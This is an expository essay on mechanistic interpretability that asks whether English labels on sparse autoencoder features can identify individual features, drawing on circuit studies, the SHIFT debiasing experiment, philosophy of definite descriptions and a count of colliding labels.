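# Can natural-language labels identify the features in explanations of language models?

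## How a feature gets its label, and what it takes for a label to refer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts inside it that produce that behaviour. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Explanations of the model start from these vectors, but nobody can read them directly. Since 2023, researchers have commonly broken each vector into "features" with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the larger model's activity. They then label each feature with a few words of English, such as "plural nouns".

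McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the usual number of features at 100,000 to 10 million per model, which is why language models now write so many of the labels. McCann objects that studies of circuits, steering and auditing then use phrases like "the plural nouns feature" as though they identified one definite thing in the model. Whether such a phrase can do that depends on what a feature is and how it gets its label.

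### From neurons to features

A neuron is part of a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) and contributes one number to the activation vector there. Neurons would be the obvious units to label, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A label for such a neuron will be a list, and readers can't tell from the list which item the neuron was responding to on a given occasion.

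Their main explanation for this is superposition. A model can draw more distinctions than it has neurons if it represents each distinction with its own combination of neurons, that is, a direction in the space of activations, rather than a single neuron. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few of the distinctions matter at any one token.

Training can give a neuron several meanings even without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower loss is better, so training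 favours the neuron with two meanings.

The remedy is to look for the directions and leave the neurons alone. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had proposed the same thing a few weeks earlier. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + error

Here x is the activation vector at one token, and i runs over all the features in the autoencoder's dictionary. Each vᵢ is a unit vector that gives the direction of feature i, and it is the same for every text. The nonnegative number fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active at this token. The vector b is a constant offset. The error is the part of x that the sum leaves out.

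A second formula settles when a feature is active:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ are also learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. So every feature has an activation rule (wᵢ and cᵢ) and a separate direction (vᵢ). Training adjusts all of these to keep the error small, while a penalty on the total activation pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. This makes the activations "sparse" and the sum short enough to read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries of up to about 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time.

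Features seem easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and one of the team then rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small (162 features and neurons in total), and the rater, though blinded, was an author. The dictionary also misses some of what the layer does, so even a label for every feature would leave part of the layer's activity unexplained. When the team replaced that activity with the reconstruction from their main dictionary of 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer normally brings to its predictions.

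*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores transcoders as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it approximates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder redescribes a single state. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in a later one, because the analysis no longer has to pass through thousands of separate neurons. Researchers call the units of both networks features and label them in the same way.

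### From features to labels

Automated labelling goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 and then scored its own explanations. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that does this for features.

The researchers first ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. Then, for each feature, they gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a concise description of what the excerpts had in common. People can also do this step, and often have for small sets of features. One feature in the paper was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement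 or change". The cost was about $200 per million features.

The last step is to score the label. A second language model, the judge, receives the label and a set of new excerpts, but no other information about the feature. It predicts whether the feature is active in each excerpt, and the detection score measures how often it is right. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activate the feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that do not.

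Suppose, as an invented example, that feature 4127 is most active on these four texts: "the enzymes bind", "these electrons lose energy", "two samples were lost" and "such proteins fold". In each text, the active token is the plural noun, so the labeller writes "plural nouns". A judge who has seen only the label then receives six more texts.

| Text | Is feature 4127 active? | Judge's guess |
|---|---|---|
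| the cells divide | yes | yes |
| both vectors are orthogonal | yes | yes |
| mice in the control group | yes | yes |
| she closed the door | no | no |
| it rained all night | no | no |
| my cousins missed the train | no | yes |

The judge gets five of six examples right, so the detection score is 0.83. It misses the example containing "cousins", which is a plural noun, because feature 4127 responds to plural nouns only in scientific prose. The label "plural nouns in scientific text" would have scored six out of six. If "he paid in cash" replaced the "cousins" example, both labels would score six out of six, and the test could not distinguish them.

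So a detection score depends on which texts are in the test. It also covers only one feature, because the judge never sees any others. Another feature might respond to plural nouns in cookery books, have the same two-word label and score equally well on its own texts. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and several groups have since devised stricter scores.

The choice of texts affects the label as well as the score. Paulo and colleagues found that a labeller who sees only the strongest activations writes a specific label that fails on the weaker ones, while a labeller who sees the whole range may write one too broad to mean much. Their list of features active on a sentence about a woman and her "awesome opportunity" includes both kinds of label. One feature, in layer 5, is labelled "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" and has a detection score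 of 0.95. Another, in layer 0, has a score of 0.68 and a label that seems too broad to pick out anything, since it covers people, places, ideas, concepts, organisations and much else.

### Index, direction and label

That list gives a number and a layer for each feature as well as a label. Bricken and colleagues write their features as strings like "A/1/2357", which stands for model A, dictionary 1, feature 2357. The last number is the feature index. Together with the model, layer and dictionary, it specifies exactly one feature, but it carries no information about what that feature responds to. If someone trains the dictionary again from a different starting point, there is no reason to expect feature 2357 to be the same sort of feature.

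The direction vᵢ is a mathematical object, and it allows operations that make no sense for an index. One can measure the angle between two directions, and Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar behaviour tend to have small angles between them. One can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. A direction need not come from a dictionary, since researchers can also get one by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for another. Such a direction may have a label, such as "the refusal direction", but it has no feature index or activation rule.

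The label is a piece of English. Someone could rewrite every label in a dictionary overnight and the model would behave as before.

People confuse describing a feature with identifying it because, in easy cases, each label fits only one feature. The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 512 features, has a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. There, "the base64 feature" identifies the feature as well as its index does. The next larger dictionary, with 4,096 features, has three base64 features. A/1/2357 fires mostly on the letters in base64 strings and A/1/2364 mostly on the digits, while A/1/1544 seems to respond to strings that encode ordinary readable text. The label "base64" is still accurate in this dictionary, but it no longer identifies a single feature. Similarly, a still larger dictionary contains over a hundred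 features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a thing inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the philosophy of mind, the internal thing is called the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents is called the content. The index specifies a vehicle, while the label describes a content, which many vehicles can share, just as many copies of a newspaper can carry the same story.

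Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and think different decompositions suit different purposes. If they are right, an index is exact only relative to a dictionary that somebody chose to train, and the 512-feature and 4,096-feature dictionaries divide the same activity in different ways. The index is still unambiguous, but A/1/2357 would then be a poor candidate for a natural part of the model in the way the liver is a natural part of the body.

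The other complication is that, on the view Williams and colleagues describe, a vehicle has a content only if the system uses it accordingly. A correlation between the vehicle and some property of the input is not enough, and detection scores measure correlation. So a label with a score of 0.95 is a well-supported description of when a feature is active, but only a hypothesis about what, if anything, the feature represents.

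### What "the plural nouns feature" could mean

"The plural nouns feature" is what philosophers call a definite description, a phrase of the form "the F". In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) held that "the", strictly used, "involves uniqueness", meaning that there must be exactly one F. He acknowledged that people will call somebody "the son" of a man who has other sons too, but he considered "a son" more accurate in that case.

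According to Russell's analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), someone who writes "The plural nouns feature makes the word 'are' more likely" asserts that there is exactly one plural nouns feature and that it makes "are" more likely. McCann found that 101 of the 722 features in a public collection labelled by hand by experts had exactly the label "plural nouns". If "the plural nouns feature" means the feature with that label, the sentence is false of this collection, even if all 101 features make "are" more likely. Specifying the layer would not generally solve this, because the 101 features are spread over 18 places in two models, an average of between five and six per place.

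Russell's advice would be to write "a plural nouns feature". The sentence may then well be true, but it has become much weaker. A colleague who wants to repeat the experiment cannot switch off "a" feature. (Sometimes researchers put several features under one label on purpose, in groups called supernodes, and then "the" can be perfectly in order because there is one group.)

Most people who write "the plural nouns feature" would find all this pedantic, because they knew which feature they meant. *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) offers a defence of their position. Suppose Smith has been murdered and Jones, on trial for it, is behaving oddly in the dock. An onlooker says, "Smith's murderer is insane." The remark is about Jones even if he is innocent, because the onlooker used the description only to direct attention to him. Donnellan calls this the referential use. A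 detective who finds the body and has no suspect in mind can use the same sentence to mean that whoever murdered Smith is insane, which Donnellan calls the attributive use. If Smith in fact killed himself, the detective has said nothing true of anybody. Donnellan also notes, following Leonard Linsky, that a speaker can refer to something even when the description fits nothing, or fits more than one thing.

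*Towards Monosemanticity* contains a clear example of the referential use. Bricken and colleagues introduce "an Arabic Script feature, A/1/3450". On Russell's account, the indefinite article is correct, because they mention several other features in the same dictionary that respond to Arabic and related scripts. One of these, A/1/3134, fires on the prefix "al-" in places where the main feature does not. A few paragraphs later they write "the Arabic script feature", and readers know which one they mean because the index has already fixed the reference. Those sentences would still be about A/1/3450 even if the label were wrong, for example if the feature had turned out to respond to right-to-left scripts in general.

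According to the encyclopedia, Saul Kripke denied that Donnellan had found two meanings. He argued that the words mean what Russell took them to mean, and that the onlooker in court merely uses them to convey a different thought. The disagreement matters little for feature labels, because on either account the feature is selected by the speaker's intention and whatever the speaker and audience both have in view, rather than by the words "plural nouns". Similarly, "The table is covered with books" does not imply that the world contains only one table, and philosophers have argued at length about which unspoken words would complete the description. For a feature, the missing words are known and short, since they only need to specify a model, a layer, a dictionary and a number.

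This defence covers only people who had a particular feature in mind before they used the label. A reader who meets "the plural nouns feature" in a diagram without an index has only the label to go on. Some uses of labels are also attributive from the start. Someone who searches a dictionary for "the deception feature", in order to watch it while the model works, wants whichever feature has that content, whether or not it is number 4127. For this purpose the label has to be true of the feature, and if they plan to watch only one feature, it has to be true of only one. This person is in the position of Donnellan's detective beside the body, and Russell's conditions apply in full.

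Researchers disagree about how well a label can identify a feature without the feature's index. Some of the disagreement is about whether better wording could ever make a label specific enough to fit only one feature. Researchers also disagree about whether a label that correctly describes the texts on which a feature is active will predict what the model does when someone changes that feature. The practical dispute is whether an auditor who looks for deception or hidden goals in a model, and who knows its features mainly by their labels, can rely on those labels.

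## Labels as names for the parts of a circuit

People usually name the parts of a machine by what they do, and a name like "the fuel pump" identifies a part when only one component has that job. The best argument that feature labels can work the same way comes from research on feature circuits, which are graphs of features and their causal links that researchers offer as explanations of a model's behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this work. Earlier circuits consisted mostly of large components, such as whole MLP layers, which usually do too many things for a short label to fit. Marks and colleagues wanted parts with narrow roles, and a way to find them without guessing in advance what they would be.

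### From a dictionary to a circuit

Their main test case was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. After "The teacher", the model should find "is" more likely than "are", and after "The teachers" the reverse. The gap between the two gives a number to explain:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The researchers trained 19 dictionaries, with over 600,000 features in all, on the model's token embeddings and on activations at several places in each layer. They replaced each activation vector with the sum of its features and the error term. Because the error term makes the sum exact, this left the model's output unchanged but let the researchers change any feature while the model ran.

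To find out whether a feature matters, they change it and see what happens to m. Suppose m is −2.0 on "The teacher", so the model favours "is". They set one feature to the value it has on "The teachers" and let the rest of the model run as usual. If m rises to −1.2, the feature's indirect effect is 0.8. In general,

IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

where x is the original text, a is the feature's activation on it, and a′ is the feature's activation on the other text. (For behaviours with no natural pair of texts, they set the feature to zero instead.)

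Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, which is too slow. The researchers therefore estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which m changes as a starts to move:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass give this estimate for all the features at once. But the gradient can change between a and a′. If the feature in the example goes from 0 to 4 and the gradient at the start is 0.15, the estimate is 0.6, which is too low. Marks and colleagues found underestimates like this in the earliest parts of the model, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between a and a′. This method, called integrated gradients, takes more computation but comes closer to the true effects.

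The last step keeps the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. A similar calculation estimates how much of one node's effect passes through another, and only links that pass a second threshold stay in the graph. In sentences built from a template, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes, so each node is identified by its token position as well as its feature index.

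None of these steps uses a label. People label the features afterwards, when they look at the remaining nodes. The same team also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm found, and published those circuits without labels.

The labels do have one advantage over the automated ones described earlier, because the annotators could label a feature by what it makes the model predict as well as by the texts that activate it. For example, "promotes plural verbs" describes what the feature does, just as "fuel pump" describes what a part of an engine does.

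### How much of the behaviour a circuit covers

A diagram of named parts is useful only if those parts do most of the work. Marks and colleagues measure this by ablating everything outside the circuit, which here means fixing each outside node at its average value for that position in the sentence. The score is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average of m for the full model, m(C) is the average with only the circuit C left intact, and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. If these were 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2, the circuit would score 1.4/2.8, or 0.5, so it would recover half of what the full model adds. The published scores leave out roughly the first third of each circuit because features there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones that produced the circuit.

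On average over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The 2025 conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* added a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, where the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The team also tried the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone. Removing only a few nodes destroyed the model's performance on the task.

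However, some of these nodes are unlabelled error terms, and the circuits did much worse without the ones in the residual stream (the running total that all the layers read from and add to). The circuits' faithfulness therefore depends partly on these unlabelled nodes.

The contrast with neurons has also not held up. That comparison treated single entries in the vectors that a layer passes on as "neurons". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked one step earlier, inside the MLP, where each number goes through a nonlinear function on its own. On the same agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and the gap between neurons and features closed.

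This weakens one argument for treating features as the model's real parts, because researchers can now find a small circuit in either set of units. It fits the view of Williams and colleagues that different decompositions suit different purposes.

Features may still be easier to label. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine-learning researchers to rate units for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 30 for neurons from the agreement circuits, 53 for randomly chosen features and 62 for features from the agreement circuits. But Marks and colleagues tested the older kind of neuron, so we can't tell from these ratings how features compare with the neurons that Arora and colleagues use.

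The volunteers also wrote descriptions, which often named a topic ("text about politics") when it was the grammar ("plural nouns") that mattered. If someone labelled the parts of an agreement circuit this way, their explanation would be useless even though the graph was correct.

### The relative-clause circuit

The most detailed example concerns sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb has to agree with "girl", not "teacher". Marks and colleagues set the threshold high to keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the labelled diagram covers about a fifth of the behaviour, although circuits of under 100 nodes cover more than half on average.

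According to their reading of the circuit, the model chooses the verb by two routes, which both start with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. On the first route, these lead directly to features that make matching verbs more likely. The second route carries the subject's number past the relative clause, using features that detect where such clauses and prepositional phrases begin and end. Features at the end of the clause then favour "has" over "have".

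The case for labels as names is strongest here. Within this circuit, a description only has to pick out one of 86 nodes, rather than one of over 600,000 features in the full set of dictionaries. Context can make clear which feature "the relative pronoun feature" refers to, as it does for "the table" in ordinary speech. The parts also appear in more than one circuit, as one would hope of real parts. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one.

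One has to count the overlap between two circuits by feature index, because they could have all the same labels without sharing a single feature. A reader who had only the labels would take the two circuits for the same mechanism.

Even a set of 86 nodes is not always small enough for labels to identify single features. In their summary figure, the researchers merge the nodes into a few groups with labels such as "noun number detection" and "verb form discriminators", and the largest group contains 48 feature nodes. The figure is a fair summary, and the appendix shows the nodes separately, but each label in the figure names a group. Later researchers group nodes in the same way in attribution graphs, which are circuits for single prompts. This study gives the best support for using labels as names, but the annotations released with it are also the source of McCann's 101 "plural nouns" features,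 the main evidence that labels collide.

### SHIFT: acting on what a feature seems to do

It is easy to give a plausible explanation of a diagram, so Marks and colleagues also tested whether people who had inspected the features could use what they had learned to change a model as they intended. They called this method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

The team trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using short professional biographies from a collection called Bias in Bios. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. The team then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time but their profession only 61.9% of the time, so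 it had mostly learned to detect gender.

The researchers computed a circuit of 67 features for this classifier. For each feature, they looked at the texts and tokens that activated it most strongly, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and ablated them.

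The table below shows the results on the balanced set. Guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender, and the last column shows profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT (people chose 55 features to ablate) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
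| Skyline (balanced data determined the 55 features) | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Skyline with 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The "skyline" is meant to show how well one could choose features with information that the human judges lacked. The team used the balanced data, with its gender labels, to find and ablate the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy. The judges had no examples that separated gender from profession, so they relied on their own reading of what each feature did. Their choices matched the skyline's accuracy on profession and beat its accuracy on the worst group by 13 points.

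This is good evidence that people can look at a feature and correctly judge what it contributes, at least in this task. It does not show that a label would have been enough, because the judges could examine each feature's texts and effects and never had to identify a feature from its label. Any label they wrote recorded a conclusion they had already drawn from that evidence.

The task also did not require each label to be unique. Someone removing every gender feature needs to know which features relate to gender, and can tell this even if 20 of them share the label "female pronouns". So SHIFT did not test whether a label can identify one particular feature.

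### An easy test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution about how far the result extends. It repeated the professor-and-nurse experiment but ablated features only in the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer has processed the context. Profession accuracy still reached 86%, compared with 88% when it also ablated features in the layers.

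An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, confirms this with the original 55 features. Ablating only the 10 embedding features gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a classifier, without using any features, gave 93.7% accuracy.

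Much of the success came from features that respond to particular words. These are the easiest features to describe, because an embedding feature can't depend on context, so "the word 'she'" may describe it completely. A feature for deception, or for saying what the user wants to hear, would be much harder to judge. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple a test and that SHIFT itself may well be sound.

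### Replacing the human judge

If labels are to serve as names in large models, someone will have to act on them without inspecting every feature. Automating SHIFT might have tested this by having a language model make the decisions from labels alone, but the first attempt gave the model more information than that. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five texts that most activated a feature and the five tokens that the feature most promoted, and asked how strongly the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or nursing. They compared its ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they had adjusted the prompt on 60 examples, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to rate related features as unrelated.

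Examples can be enough for a judgement without any label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test in which judges saw texts that activate a feature and decided whether it would be active on another text. They could do this without a written description, and a language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.85. A judge who has the examples may therefore gain little from the label, in which case success with both is weak evidence about the label alone.

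Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare dictionaries, and the judge was nearly dispensable for that purpose, since dictionaries' scores with and without it correlated at 0.81. They therefore offered a cheaper version without the judge, which trains a second classifier to detect the unwanted signal and ablates the features that affect this classifier most. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes this version as Spurious Correlation Removal. It is essentially the skyline from the original study, and it selects features without anyone reading their labels or anything else about them.

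The automated score also seems to be a poor test of dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked the score as four dictionaries trained. With ten features ablated, which is a standard setting, the score fell for two of them, as though training had made them worse. On artificial data, where the true features are known, the score was negatively correlated with quality when the test ablated many features. Chanin recommends against using it to evaluate sparse autoencoders. These findings don't undo the original SHIFT result, which rested on human judgement, but the automated scores can't be counted as replications of it.

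A small experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing labels alone. The researchers trained classifiers on eight features at a time from Gemma 2 9B and chose three tasks where the classifiers did badly on a new kind of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature. Then o1 ranked the features by how relevant their labels were to the task, with instructions to put those likely to mislead at the bottom. The researchers kept only the top-ranked features and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

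Going from eight features to one raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, identifying politicians, the paper describes a change of 0.077 as an increase but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which makes sense only if AUC fell. So the labels carried some useful information about which features to drop, but the gains were small compared with what the classifiers had lost on the new texts, and three tasks is a small sample.

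One of those tasks shows what a judge can miss by reading only a label. The classifier had to detect the phrase "living room", and o1 ranked a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" first. This feature alone had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on the new texts, which were in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active on every translation than on the English, and not active at all on the French. The label was true, but o1 could not tell from it that the feature was largely confined to English.

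Elsewhere in the study, the label was wrong. A single feature classified whether a place was in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge who had only the label would have rejected the feature for that task, though a person who saw what it responded to, as the judges in SHIFT did, would probably have kept it.

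## Labels as descriptions that fit many features

A label that is true of one feature may also be true of many others. In *Descriptive Collision*, published in May 2026, McCann argues that this happens too often for labels to identify individual features. The evidence is a count of the labels that Marks and colleagues wrote by hand for the features in their circuits. This count is good evidence that researchers reuse labels heavily when they explain circuits, but much weaker evidence of how often features share a label elsewhere.

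### How much a label narrows the search

McCann calls the set of all features with the same label a collision cluster. A label identifies a feature on its own only if the cluster has a single member. But a label that four features share is still of some use, since it rules out all the others. McCann measures this partial success with a standard quantity from information theory, mutual information, and calls it descriptive resolution:

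I(F;A) = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

Here F is a feature picked at random from the N features that have labels, A is its label, and nₐ is the number of features with label a. The first term is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find F without knowing its label. With the label known, it still takes log₂ nₐ questions to find F among the features that share it, and the sum averages this number over all the features. The difference is the information the labels give about F, in bits.

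Suppose a collection has eight features with these invented labels:

| Label | Features with this label | Questions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4 | 2 |
| "she" | 2 | 1 |
| years | 1 | 0 |
| closing brackets | 1 | 0 |

Without labels, three questions are enough, because each halves the number of candidates, from eight to four to two to one. With labels, an average of (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.25 questions are still needed. The labels therefore supply 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58%.

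Resolution measures only whether labels differ from each other, not whether they are true. Replacing the four labels with four different nonsense words would leave the resolution at 1.75 bits, and a dictionary with a different false label on every feature would have perfect resolution. Labels need high resolution to work as names, but checking that they describe the features correctly requires a separate test.

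### The count

McCann's collection contains 722 features from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B but only 235 different labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other, so a reader could identify only the remaining 129 from the label alone. Identifying one feature in the collection takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of these, or 70%.

The paper's average of 3.07 features per label (722 / 235) understates the problem because it gives a label with one feature the same weight as a label with 101. In the toy collection, the average label covers two features, but half of the features are in a cluster of four, and the average feature is in a cluster of 2.75. Students find classes more crowded than the school's average class size for the same reason. In the real collection, "plural nouns" alone contributes 101 × 101 / 722, or 14.1, to the average cluster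 size per feature, and the other large clusters in McCann's table bring that average to at least 20. Someone who picks a feature at random and reads its label should therefore expect about 19 other features to share that label, not two.

However, one label, "plural nouns", accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 missing bits, about a third. The other 105 shared labels cover 492 features, an average of about 4.7 each.

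The paper's subtotals of 470 and 277 features add up to 746 after removing one duplicate, which doesn't match its total of 722. If 24 features dropped out of the analysis, the true proportion with a shared label could be from 79% to 86%, so the main finding would still hold.

The other discrepancy could have mattered more. According to the text, the 101 "plural nouns" features are in 18 layers and four kinds of component, such as MLPs and attention. According to the table, they are at 18 sites, where a site is one component in one layer. Eighteen layers with four components each would give up to 72 sites, so naming the site might leave the reader with only one or two candidates. With 18 sites, naming the site still leaves at least 2.5 of the 6.7 bits needed to find a feature in this cluster.

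### Why detection scores miss collisions

McCann also argues that detection scores can't reveal any of this, and offers a short proof. In symbols, the score of a label E for a feature f is:

S(f, E) = share of texts t for which J(t, E) = a_f(t)

J(t, E) is the judge's guess about text t, and a_f(t) is whether feature f is active on t. Suppose features f and g have the same label and are active on exactly the same texts. The judge sees only the label and the text, so its guesses are the same for f and g. The correct answers are also the same, so the two scores are equal. Both scores could be a perfect 1.0 even though nobody can tell from the label which feature a writer means.

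The proof is valid, but it relies on the very strong assumption that the two features are active on exactly the same texts. No description of when such features are active could separate them, however detailed. Features with the same label will usually differ on some texts, so a more precise description could separate them.

When features with the same label differ in when they are active, a detection score can reflect the difference. Suppose one feature is active on warships and another on cruise ships, and both are labeled "ships". Given a text about a destroyer, the judge will guess that both features are active and will be wrong about one of them. More generally, if two features share a label and are tested on the same texts, and they differ on a fraction d of those texts, the judge's error rates for the two must add up to at least d, so their average score can't be higher than 1 − d/2.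 For example, two features that differ on 40% of the texts can't average more than 0.80.

In practice, though, each feature is tested separately, often with a random sample of the texts on which it is inactive. Few random texts mention warships, so the test for the cruise-ship feature would seldom include an example that shows its label is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* partly addresses this problem by choosing inactive texts that resemble the active ones, which makes overly broad labels easier to catch.

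McCann's argument doesn't need the assumption of identical activations. The only feature in the formula for S(f, E) is f, so giving the label "ships" to another hundred features wouldn't change the existing scores. This weaker claim is true of any score that tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes two scores that take the other features into account.

McCann goes too far, however, in concluding that neglecting collisions inflates the reported interpretability of features by about a third of the bits needed to identify one. Detection scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, and that prediction is no less accurate if the label also fits 100 other features. The mistake is to treat a high score as evidence that the label identifies the feature.

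### How collision differs from polysemanticity

Before McCann, critics of labels concentrated on features that respond to several unrelated things, and on labels that fail to mention all of them. Collision is the reverse problem, in which one description fits several features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a framework for judging dictionaries that includes a separate requirement for each problem. Every feature should stand for one concept (monosemanticity), and every concept should have one feature (non-redundancy).

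A dictionary can have unique labels without having monosemantic features, and vice versa. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. It is polysemantic, but the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would probably be unique, and so would identify it. In McCann's collection, ten features at a single site are labelled "she". Each may respond to only one thing, but a reader can't tell from the label which of the ten a writer means.

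Features can have colliding labels without being redundant. Zhang and Wang call features redundant when their directions are nearly identical. The ten "she" features might be redundant in this sense, or they might be active in ten different contexts that the annotator didn't record. Better wording would help in the second case but probably not in the first. McCann compared only the labels, so the count can't show which case applies.

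Zhang and Wang's results suggest that near-copies may be common among the features that researchers care about most. They tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features responsible for the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Researchers select the features in a circuit by their effect on the output, rather than by their share of activation. But if features with a larger share of activation also tend to have a larger effect on the output, a circuit will contain more near-copies than a random sample from the same dictionary.

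McCann argues that any labelling process will produce collisions because there are far fewer short descriptions than features, so the annotators aren't at fault. The arithmetic is unconvincing, since a thousand common words make a million two-word phrases and these annotators needed 722. They kept to a small stock of grammatical terms, which was sensible for explaining grammar. The collisions are therefore partly due to a habit that a labeller with different instructions might not have.

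### Rereading a claim about a circuit

McCann suggests reading "the model uses a [label] feature to do X" to mean that the model does X with one of the features that have that label, while keeping in mind how many such features there are. On this reading, "Pythia-70M uses a plural nouns feature to choose 'are' over 'is'" means that one of the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" helps Pythia choose "are".

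That number is too high for this sentence, because some of the 101 features belong to Gemma and can't affect Pythia. The sentence specifies the model, and a careful writer would specify the site too, so the interesting question is how much ambiguity remains at one site in one model.

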